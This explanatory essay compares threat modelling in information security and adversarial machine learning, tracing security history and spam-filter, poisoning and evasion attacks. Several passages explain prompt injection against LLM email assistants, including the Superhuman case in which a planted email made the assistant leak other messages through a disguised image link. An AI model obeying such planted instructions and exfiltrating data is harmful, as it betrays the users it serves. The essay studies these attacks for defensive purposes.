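# How Machine Learning and Information Security Came to Model Threats Differently

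## What are the two fields, and what does each mean by a threat?

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the computer systems that hold it, against people who would read it, alter it or cut off access to it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend learned models, which are programs that get their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Since about 2023 both fields have worked on assistants that run on a language model and can read a user's mail, open files and send messages. The two fields tend to describe an attack on such an assistant differently, and the description affects what people try to fix.

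Most people in information security are practitioners who work for software companies, banks, hospitals, government agencies and consultancies. They mainly produce patches, security advisories, access rules, incident reports and tests of clients' networks. The field's academic researchers publish at four leading conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS.

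Adversarial machine learning is closer to a pure research community. Its members work mostly at universities and in the research groups of technology companies, and they usually write papers that introduce an attack or a defence and report how it performed on a shared dataset. They publish at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, and at the security conferences. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the four security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89% evaluated only neural networks, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% used benchmarks in their experiments. The literature as a whole is far larger. Vassilev, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported that a search of one preprint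 archive in July 2024 returned more than 11,354 items since 2021.

### Terms

Security practitioners usually sort harms into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, when someone reads what they should not; loss of integrity, when someone changes what they should not; and loss of availability, when legitimate users cannot get at the system. NIST's glossary defines a *threat* broadly, as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation's operations, its assets or individuals through an information system. A *vulnerability* is narrower, a weakness in a product that lets someone violate its security. NIST's glossary collects more than a dozen official definitions of the term. One refers to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Several others refer to a violation of the system's security policy, which requires somebody to have decided what the system must never do. The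 teaching definitions in Brooklyn College's *Information Security* describe an exploit as the tool that makes use of the weakness. A supplier can therefore block one exploit and leave the vulnerability in place.

A threat model describes what the defender is protecting, from whom, and what that attacker knows and can do. Security practitioners also use the term for the work of producing one, typically by drawing how data flows through a product and asking what could go wrong wherever data passes from one part to another. In machine learning papers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, a threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy in relation to a machine learning model. An attacker with full knowledge of the model's internals has white-box access, while one who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access. Apruzzese and colleagues object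 that this scheme covers only the model, even though a deployed model is one component of a larger system.

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. It contains a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A gradient measures how fast the model's error rises or falls as each number being adjusted changes. Developers train a model by using the gradient to change the parameters so that the error shrinks. An attacker with white-box access can instead compute the gradient for the input and use it to increase the error, altering the pixels of a photograph slightly until the classifier gets it wrong. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

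A large language model (LLM), trained on a great deal of text, continues whatever text it receives. An LLM agent connects such a model to tools. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of the field, describes a loop in which the software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function the model has selected), and puts the result into the next prompt. Instructions and data therefore reach the model through the same channel.

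Prompt injection takes advantage of that with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text in as the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) describes the indirect form, in which the text sits in a web page, email or document that the model reads on a user's behalf. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for example by giving dangerous advice.

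People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that others were using the term for jailbreaks. Under Willison's definitions, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself. The two also tend to have different victims. The user carries out a jailbreak, but an indirect injection comes from a third party and often harms the user.

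### One inbox, described twice

A user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. The assistant can read the user's inbox, open the user's files and send mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a line telling the assistant to find a private file, such as a salary spreadsheet, and forward it to an outside address.

A machine learning researcher would probably begin with the input. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a paper on defences for agents, puts this kind of case into symbols. The user's task *x* is benign, but one observation *o*, an item the agent reads along the way, is adversarial. The attacker cannot change the model's parameters or the surrounding software. The attack succeeds if the agent treats the planted text as authoritative and does something unauthorised as a result.

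A researcher can learn very little from a single inbox, so they build many, with different wordings, tasks and defences. If *k* of *n* attempts reach the attacker's goal, the attack success rate is *k/n*. A good defence lowers that rate without making the assistant worse at summarising mail. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) was a public contest on almost exactly this problem. Contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant, and an attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the email got past the defences and the assistant made the intended tool call. Contestants knew which defences they faced. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened those defences and ran the contest again.

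A security engineer would more likely begin by drawing the product and marking its assets, which are the salary file, the rest of the mailbox, and the user's ability to send mail under their own name. The engineer would then mark the trust boundaries, the places where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. Anyone can put text in the inbox, and here a stranger's text ends up in the same prompt as the user's request. Next the engineer would look at permissions. Summarising the morning's messages requires only reading them, yet the assistant can also open files and send mail. This breaks the rule of least privilege, that a component should get only the permissions its task needs. Finally, the engineer would ask how much damage the worst email a stranger could write would do, whether anyone would notice, and whether anyone could undo it. The exact wording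 of the hostile message hardly matters to this analysis, though building an assistant that respects the analysis is harder.

These are simplified types. Plenty of machine learning researchers draw the diagram, plenty of security engineers run the benchmark, and many people belong to both fields. Hyrum Anderson, for instance, co-wrote both *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and the NIST taxonomy. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), who come from Google, Meta, smaller companies and three universities, still judge in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that most of the literature on agent security takes the AI standpoint and lacks the systems perspective. The contrast is best read as one between habits of description. The habits differ in who the adversary is, what counts as a failure, and what gives assurance, meaning grounds for believing that a system meets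 its security requirements.

### Adversary

Machine learning papers define the adversary mostly by what it can do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies adversaries by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The stranger in the example would be an external attacker, probably with black-box knowledge, who makes a one-shot attempt to breach confidentiality. Researchers often assume the worst case within such limits, where the attacker makes the best possible use of its powers. They can leave out what the attack would cost and whether anyone would bother to try it.

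Practitioners have trouble leaving it out. Apruzzese and colleagues treat practical security as a matter of economics. In their view, any attacker with enough resources will get in, so a defence is meant to raise the attacker's costs, and it has costs of its own. The stranger is then someone who has a reason to want salary data and can choose how to get it, for example by sending a phishing email to the payroll office. Information security's way of modelling threats grew out of shared computers, while machine learning's grew largely out of spam filters and image classifiers.

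The fields can also disagree about what an adversary can attack. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, follows security convention by starting with a trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. These include the operating system, the hardware and the language model's weights (its parameters). The paper therefore excludes attacks that poison the weights, extract the model, or use optimisation to find text that steers it. This is a reasonable way to limit a systems paper, but it leaves out much of what adversarial machine learning researchers study.

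### Failure

Something very close to the salary example happened in Superhuman, a commercial email service. The security company PromptArmor describes the flaw in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* and reported it to Superhuman on 5 December 2025. A user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, and one of the emails contained an injection. The assistant followed it and built a link to the attacker's Google Form, with the contents of other emails filled in as the answer. It then presented the link as the address of an image, and the user's browser submitted the form by trying to load the image. The user did not have to click on anything, or even open the hostile email.

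Someone who studies models would say this system failed because the model followed text it should only have summarised. Willison (2026) instead traced the root cause to Superhuman's content security policy, the rules about which sites a page may load material from. The policy blocked unknown domains but allowed Google's document site, which also hosts forms that anyone can create. Both accounts are accurate, but the first suggests training the model to ignore such text, while the second suggests closing the route by which data could leave. Closing that route alone would not have been enough, because PromptArmor found a second in the same product. The assistant's web search could open any address, including one with stolen data attached to the end.

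The two fields also record failures differently. A benchmark would count the Superhuman attack as one more success, with the same weight as an attack that leaked trivial information. Following security practice, Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on 8 December and began deploying fixes the next day, and PromptArmor delayed publication until 12 January 2026, an arrangement known as coordinated disclosure. For an earlier injection by email, Microsoft issued a CVE, an entry in the public system that gives each known product vulnerability an identifier.

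The older categories of harm also don't cover everything. Vassilev and colleagues apply integrity and availability to AI systems and recast confidentiality as privacy, but for generative models they add "misuse enablement", in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on use. Many jailbreaks belong in this added category. A user who gets forbidden advice from a chatbot may not have read anyone's secrets, altered anyone's data or taken the service down.

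### Assurance

The meaning of a low attack success rate depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat compared figures from the report that the AI company Anthropic released with its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, one injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% within 24 attempts (1 − 0.822²⁴ ≈ 0.99). The slower rise suggests that some test scenarios were much harder to break than others. An average hides this variation, which matters because an attacker who can choose the target will look for the easy ones.

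An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to others. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, invited the public to email an agent running on the same model and make it leak a secret file. The only defence was a prompt of about fifteen lines. About 4,000 emails failed, and the total later reached 6,000 without a leak. That total would put the true success rate below roughly 0.05% with 95% confidence (3 divided by 6,000, a standard approximation) only if the emails were a random sample of all possible attacks, and they were not. Irarrázaval noted that most were one-shot attempts, and that after a few hundred the agent began skipping emails as probable attacks, which it would not have done with a normal inbox. Willison (2026) took the result as a sign that training against injection is working, but still advised against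 any deployment in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

That advice reflects security engineers' preference for arguing from a system's design. If the design leaves no path from a stranger's email to the "send" function, nobody needs to estimate how often the model would follow one. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a component that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, where an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They also concede that provable defences may be impossible when the component that must be trusted is itself a language model.

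Design arguments can also fail when one of their assumptions is false. Superhuman's content security policy was a fixed rule of the kind security engineers favour. It worked as written, but it relied on the false assumption that requests to Google's document site were harmless.

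## How did information security come to picture its attackers?

In the early 1960s, a computer that processed secret information usually served one user at a time. Operators ran a job, removed its tapes and printouts, and loaded the next one. The armed forces could protect such a machine by putting it in a guarded room and vetting everyone who went in. By the middle of the decade, manufacturers were selling time-sharing computers, which switched between many users' programs so quickly that each person seemed to have the machine to themselves. The users' programs and data sat in memory together, and the operating system had to keep them apart. An attacker could now be one of the users, working at an authorised terminal.

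### The malicious user

In October 1967 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised a task force on the problem. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually known as the Ware report after the task force's chairman, Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. It was originally confidential, and Rand reissued it for the public in 1979.

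The Defense Science Board's task force considered accidents, wiretaps, stray radiation from circuits, agents on the staff, and legitimate users who go looking for other people's files. To guard against such users, it wrote, the design problem is to stop someone who knows how the access controls work and wants to manipulate them. If the access codes are four-digit numbers, for example, the user can try numbers until one opens a file. The user might also find a trap door, an entry point that bypasses the controls. A programmer may have left it open by mistake or on purpose. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and every terminal and line had physical protection, but not an open one, with uncleared users on unprotected lines.

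The US Air Force wanted open systems anyway. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a plan for building them. James Anderson had served on the Ware task force and wrote the new study with a panel of specialists. Two Air Force commands told the panel that less than 1% of the data in their planned systems was classified, but they still had to secure the whole system to protect that data. In some places, a terminal that handled only unclassified work needed its own vault and encryption equipment.

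Anderson's panel called the threat the "malicious user", partly to avoid arguments about motive, since officials tended to dismiss talk of planted agents as paranoid. Motive made no difference to the designer, because a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee both had an account and could write programs. The panel thought defences against outsiders were already adequate and well understood, which looks optimistic now. But it expected trouble from networks, where one compromised computer could collect secrets from the others by sending requests that looked legitimate.

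Operating systems of the time usually ran with unrestricted access to memory because they served every user. When a program requested a service, the operating system often could not tell which user was asking, so it could not check whether that user was entitled to the data involved. A malicious user could therefore try to get the operating system to fetch data that their own program could not reach. These systems contained 100,000 instructions or more, and a flaw in almost any of them might compromise the whole machine, so the entire operating system was part of what is now called the trusted computing base.

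Anderson proposed to shrink the part that had to be correct. At its centre is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It also checks the kind of access, since permission to read a file does not imply permission to change it. The mechanism that does this has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
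- It runs on every access, including those the operating system makes on a user's behalf.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

This mechanism and the code that manages logins and permissions form the security kernel. If the kernel works, a mistake elsewhere in the operating system does much less damage, because the faulty code still has to go through the monitor.

The condition about size reflects the panel's distrust of testing by attack. The panel noted that experienced programmers could easily break into commercial systems, but even a failed break-in would not have reassured it, because an undiscovered route might remain and the supplier's next update might open another. Patching known holes tended to hide the routes without fixing the underlying weakness. The panel wanted designers to start from a formal statement of what "secure" meant for a particular system,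 covering its use, its environment, the threat and the permissions to enforce. For the Air Force, the threat was the malicious user. This statement was effectively a threat model, though the panel did not call it one, and the panel expected a different threat to produce a different definition of security. It presented the approach as a hypothesis and doubted that anyone could afford to rebuild existing systems this way.

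### Design principles for systems with flaws

Jerome Saltzer, another member of the Ware task force, took up the problem with Michael Schroeder. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described security as a negative requirement. An engineer can show that a system does something by making it do it. To show that a system prevents all unauthorised use, the engineer has to have anticipated every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious:

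- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough to inspect.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless someone has granted it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: do not rely on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give each program and user only the permissions the job needs.
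- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people use it correctly.

Their example of an airline shows least privilege in practice. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for the flights they handle. The airline may want to keep that power from reservation agents, so that a police request for a list goes to the right level of management. A thief who steals a reservation agent's password can then interfere with the bookings of people whose names they know, but cannot print a list of everyone on the plane.

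Complete mediation matters when permissions change. Suppose the airline moves a boarding agent to another flight at noon. If the system checked the agent's permissions only at login that morning, it would let the agent keep printing the old flight's list all afternoon. For this reason Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They also pointed out that the check works only if the system can reliably identify the source of each request.

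They described the principles as warnings and did not claim that following them makes a system secure. They were even more cautious about "work factor", an idea from physical security that compares the cost of defeating a mechanism with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 passwords of four letters. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that makes a million guesses a second tries them all in under half a second. For many computer protections, however, this calculation is not possible. An attacker cannot defeat a correct access check by trying harder, and has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a programming error. Nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

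### The cryptographer's adversary

Cryptographers had been thinking about a powerful enemy for much longer. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883, when armies were sending secrets by telegraph. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives them in English. The best known is that it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals the system, so only the key has to stay secret. Users can replace a stolen key far more easily than a whole system. Claude Shannon, who later put the study of ciphers on a mathematical basis, shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Saltzer and Schroeder's open design principle applies the same idea to computers.

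By the 1980s cryptographers were also assuming that the attacker controlled the network. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, studied public-key encryption, in which anyone can use B's published function to encrypt a message that only B can decrypt. They assumed that nobody could break the encryption, but that a "saboteur" could obtain any message on the network, alter or replay it, and impersonate other people. The saboteur is also a legitimate user who can start conversations, much like Anderson's malicious user.

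One of their examples needs only a few steps:

1. A wants to send B a secret, M. A sends E_B(M), labelled with A's name. Under the protocol, B should reply by sending M back, encrypted for the sender.
2. The saboteur, Z, intercepts the message, replaces A's name with Z's own, and sends it on to B.
3. B follows the rules and replies to Z with E_Z(M).
4. Z decrypts the reply and reads M.

Z's attack works without breaking the encryption. A can prevent it by encrypting A's name along with M, so that Z cannot change the name, and Dolev and Yao proved that this version resists anything their saboteur can do. Their next result is a good reason to distrust intuition about protocols. Adding another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol makes it insecure again, because Z can send captured text to A in new conversations, and A's replies gradually strip off the layers.

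Dolev and Yao also counted a protocol as insecure when the attack depended on A contacting B again later, which might never happen. They wrote that they were concerned with "the worst-case possibility". Their model assumes a powerful attacker in most respects, but it idealises encryption by leaving out weaknesses that real encryption can have. Cryptographers have broken a protocol that had a security proof based on this kind of model.

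A different line of work dealt with the encryption itself, by defining security as a game between an adversary and a "challenger". Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, gives a standard version for public-key encryption. The challenger generates a pair of keys and hands over the public one. The adversary chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁. The challenger secretly picks a bit *b*, either 0 or 1, by the equivalent of a coin toss, encrypts the corresponding message and returns the result. The adversary then has to guess which message it was. If the guess is *b̂*, the adversary's advantage is

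|Pr[*b̂* = *b*] − 1/2|

Pr[*b̂* = *b*] is the probability that the guess is right. An adversary who guesses blindly is right half the time and has an advantage of 0. One who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01, and one who is always right has an advantage of 0.5. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap from 1/2 counts. An adversary who is wrong 90% of the time has learned a good deal, since reversing every answer would make 90% of them right.

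The encryption is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in that parameter. Its advantage is negligible if, as the parameter grows, it eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial.

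A public-key scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails this definition. The adversary has the public key, so it can encrypt m₀ and m₁ itself, see which result matches the ciphertext it was given, and win every time. To meet the definition, public-key encryption has to involve randomness. Shoup traces the definition to Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), whose scheme gives each bit many possible encodings.

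Cryptographers cannot test every efficient adversary, so they usually argue by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could win the game could also solve some underlying hard problem (Stebila, 2014, *Provable security*). For the ElGamal encryption scheme, Shoup proves that an adversary's advantage equals the advantage of some efficient algorithm at a particular problem in algebra. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, the adversary cannot do noticeably better than guessing, even with a method nobody has thought of yet. However, the guarantee applies only within the game, where the adversary sees a public key and a ciphertext but cannot bribe the recipient or put a camera behind the desk.

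### Attackers with budgets

Companies that sell software or run networks have to worry about attacks that use bribes or cameras, but they have limited money and must decide which attacks to defend against. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, argued that "security" means little until someone asks "Secure from whom?" or "Secure for how long?" An attack tree is a way to work through those questions. The method has roots in safety engineering. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, it descends from the threat logic trees that Weiss introduced in 1991, which closely resemble the fault trees engineers use to trace how a machine might fail.

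The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the ways to reach it branch out below. Schneier's example is opening a safe. A thief could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so the cost of reaching the goal is that of the cheapest method. Some branches require several steps. To overhear the combination, the thief has to get the owner to say it and be listening, so the costs of both steps are added.

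In Schneier's made-up figures for opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to the next cheapest method, presumably hiring thugs to make threats. A defence against one attack can't raise the attacker's costs above the cost of the cheapest alternative.

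Security economics builds on this kind of reasoning. A thief who cares only about profit will attack if *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the loot and *C* is the cost of trying, including the risk of punishment. If the safe holds $100,000, the bribe was worth trying at any chance of success above 20%. After the pay rise, the thief needs a chance above 60%. The pay rise makes robbery less profitable, though the safe can still be opened. The owner also has a budget, and should stop adding defences when the next one costs more than the losses it would prevent.

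The sums depend on who is attacking. Schneier noted that organised criminals may accept the risk of jail and terrorists may accept death, while bored graduate students rarely use blackmail. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a handbook for server administrators, adds that an attacker who has to hire help faces different costs from a skilled one who works alone. Real figures are also hard to get, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. The price of an attack that needs an undiscovered bug is mostly guesswork, and it can fall quickly once someone finds the bug.

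Microsoft needed a method that ordinary product teams could use. The internal paper *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave them six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. In a web shop where customers log in through a browser, a server handles orders and a database stores records, the categories might apply as follows.

| Category | What could happen in the shop | A common defence |
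|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of identity | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password | A second proof of identity at login |
| Tampering with data | A customer changes the price that the browser sends with an order | The server looks up the price itself |
| Repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop cannot prove otherwise | A log that users cannot alter |
| Information disclosure | A customer changes the order number in a web address and sees a stranger's order | The server checks who owns each order |
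| Denial of service | Somebody floods the server with requests | Limits on requests from each visitor |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary customer opens the page where staff issue refunds | The server checks the user's role on every request |

Two of these failures, the stranger's order and the refund page, are lapses in complete mediation. A team that had never read Saltzer and Schroeder could still find them by going down the list. Shostack (2008) describes the later routine in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* and presents it as practical for non-experts. Teams draw how data flows through the product, then apply STRIDE to each element. University courses still teach this routine, as in *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025).

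There is some evidence that the exercise finds real problems. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), an employee who had worked with customers for about nine months reported finding insecure designs in every engagement, but there was no comparison with reviewers who used another method. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* also acknowledges that checking a product part by part cannot prove the whole secure. Two components that each resist spoofing may fail when connected, often because the connection breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

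STRIDE classifies what could go wrong, with little regard to who would do it. The team considers the attacker's and the defender's priorities when it decides what to fix. Kohnfelder and Garg accepted that a team could often reasonably leave some denial-of-service threats unfixed, provided it identified them and gave its reasons.

### Two adversaries in one field

Information security has always had more than one picture of its attacker. Cryptographers assume a worst-case adversary who knows the system, makes the best possible use of its powers and is limited only by computing time. Anderson's malicious user is similar, since its motive is irrelevant and it can exploit any flaw. Practitioners more often picture a criminal with a limited budget who wants to avoid jail and will take the easiest way in.

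Schneier used the email encryption program PGP to show how much the two can differ. Users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, which matters against an adversary who attacks the mathematics. But a criminal would more likely install a program that records the victim's typing, and a longer key does nothing to stop that. Schneier compared relying on key length to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. Still, criminals have to look for other ways in partly because worst-case analysis has made the encryption hard to break. The economic approach can also fail badly if the defender misjudges the attacker's budget or if an expensive attack becomes cheap.

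Adversarial machine learning is closer to cryptography, since it also tends to assume the worst case. In the white-box setting, the attacker has every parameter of the model, which may leave the defender with no secret. This attacker is in one respect even stronger than Kerckhoffs's enemy, who has the system but lacks the key. Cryptographers can assume such a strong adversary because they can often show that breaking the system would require solving a problem they have good reason to think is hard. Defenders of learned models have rarely had such a problem to build on.

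## How did machine learning come to picture its attackers?

A developer who builds a spam filter usually trains it on one set of labelled emails and tests it on another. If the filter sorts 98% of the test emails correctly, the developer expects it to do about as well on tomorrow's mail. This expectation depends on an assumption common in most machine learning, that the training data, the test data and all later inputs are independent draws from the same probability distribution. The assumption is called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If it holds, tomorrow's emails will be new to the filter but should contain much the same words in much the same proportions.

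The assumption can fail even without an attacker. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, mention image classifiers that may do worse on photographs from a different camera. An attacker, though, makes it fail on purpose. A spammer who works out which kind of message gets through can send only that kind, so the mail no longer follows the old distribution. The messages also stop being independent, because the spammer writes each one based on whether the last got through. The developer's 98% was accurate for the mail it was measured on, which people wrote before the filter existed.

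### An adversary in the training data

Learning theorists had studied hostile sources of data well before anyone attacked a spam filter. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988), Michael Kearns and Ming Li supposed that each training example has some probability *β* of coming from an adversary who knows the learning algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and can make the example anything. They proved that, for almost any set of rules worth learning, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below *ε* unless *β* is less than *ε*/(1 + *ε*).

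Suppose, for example, that two candidate rules for spotting spam disagree about a tenth of all mail, and the adversary supplies one training example in eleven (*β* = 0.1/1.1). Of the other ten examples, one on average comes from the disputed tenth, with the correct label. The adversary's example also comes from the disputed tenth, but with the wrong label. The learner now has equally good evidence for both rules, and if it picks the wrong one, it will misclassify 10% of mail (*ε* = 0.1).

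This adversary resembles the cryptographer's. It has no motive or budget, and the theorem covers every learning algorithm, including ones nobody has invented.

### Spammers and their costs

Spammers had motives and budgets. Many early filters gave each word a score, positive if it was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in legitimate mail, and blocked a message if the total was too high. In *Wild Patterns*, a lecture on the field's first twenty years, Biggio (2025) gives a toy example of a filter that blocks any message scoring above 0. A stock tip contains "start" (+2), "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" (+1 each), for a total of 6. The spammer writes "st4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter doesn't recognise, and adds the word "campus" (−4). The total falls to −1 and the message gets through.

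*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled the contest between spammer and spam filter as a two-player game. The filter gains or loses points according to how it classifies each message. The spammer gains points when spam gets through but loses points for every change, because a heavily altered message no longer sells the product. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that existing methods for data that drifts over time did not let the drift depend on the classifier.

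They tested the idea on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. They then let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each message, choosing the ones that lowered its spam score most, and the filter missed all 481. For each message, their improved filter calculated which spam messages an optimal spammer could have turned into it, and how common those were. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

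That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the improved filter was built with exact knowledge of how the spammer would behave, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting, and in one version, where the spammer could add words to messages, the game never settled. The spammer added certain innocent words until the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, then dropped them, and the filter learned to treat them as signs of legitimate mail again.

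In the first round the spammer also knew every score in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and gave the attacker only a test account. The attacker sends messages to the account and sees which ones the filter blocks. They start with a legitimate email that gets through and change it step by step towards the spam they want to send, keeping only the changes the filter accepts. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a filter that adds up word scores, this procedure needs a manageable number of messages and ends with at most twice as many altered words as necessary.

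Lowd and Meek tried the attack on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against one of them, an attacker using the 1,000 most common English words typically had to alter 34 words and send about 25,000 test messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker altered only 23 words but needed 261,000 messages. In 16% of runs, the attack on this filter failed at the start because no change to the words in the body revealed anything useful. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could get around this problem and use some knowledge of spam to send far fewer messages.

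The test messages seem to matter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek compared attackers who use feedback from the filter with attackers who do not. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, a 2006 Virus Bulletin article for the security industry, reported their finding that adding random or common words without feedback did not work against the same type of filter.

Like Schneier's safe-breaker, the spammer in these papers compares the cost of an attack with its reward, although the researchers invented the spammer's costs.

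### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley, proposed a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning in three ways. The first is whether the attacker influences the training data or only the inputs to a finished model. The second is whether the attack lets something harmful through, which violates integrity, or causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, which violates availability. The third is whether the attack targets particular inputs or is indiscriminate. The paper took the concepts of integrity and availability directly from information security.

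The Berkeley group also demonstrated an attack through training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described a spammer who sends emails full of ordinary words. The filter's owner labels them as spam and retrains the filter, which learns to treat ordinary words as suspicious and starts to block legitimate mail. They found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely used filter, useless. They also showed a targeted version that stops a victim from receiving a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract the attacker wants.

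Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, at the University of Cagliari in Italy, later extended the taxonomy into a full description of an attacker. Their survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes the attacker under three headings.

The attacker's *goal* includes the kind of violation (integrity, availability or privacy), whom the attack is aimed at, and whether the attacker needs a specific error or any error will do. Someone who wants a face recognition system to mistake them for the company director needs a specific error.

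The attacker's *knowledge* is written as a list, *θ* = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*), where *D* is the training data, *X* the set of features the model uses, *f* the learning algorithm and *w* the parameters learned in training. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, and can collect similar data to train a substitute model. The attacker then attacks the substitute and hopes that the result also works on the original. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing. Someone who wants to fool a malware detector must at least know whether it analyzes a program's code or the program's behavior as it runs, because inserting code that never runs has no effect on a detector that analyzes behavior.

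The attacker's *capability* covers whether they can alter training data (poisoning) or only the inputs to a trained model (evasion), and what limits their changes. A criminal who alters malware, for example, has to keep it working.

Biggio and Roli combine the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in one expression. The attacker starts with *D*꜀, and Φ(*D*꜀) is the set of everything the attacker can turn it into. The best attack is the member of that set that maximises *A*, a score for how well an attack serves the goal given the knowledge *θ*. This makes an attack an optimisation problem, which machine learning researchers know how to work on.

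The expression does not specify how much the attacker knows. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. They conceded that this was generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst-case analysis.

### Gradients against malware detectors

Spam filters that add up word scores are easy to attack because each word always counts for the same amount. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used the gradient to deal with this. The target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file's structure and computed a score *g*(*x*), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The gradient of *g* shows which keyword counts to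 change, and in which direction, to lower the score fastest. The attacker changes the counts slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats, up to a maximum total change. Since removing objects from a PDF tends to break it, the attacker can only add keywords.

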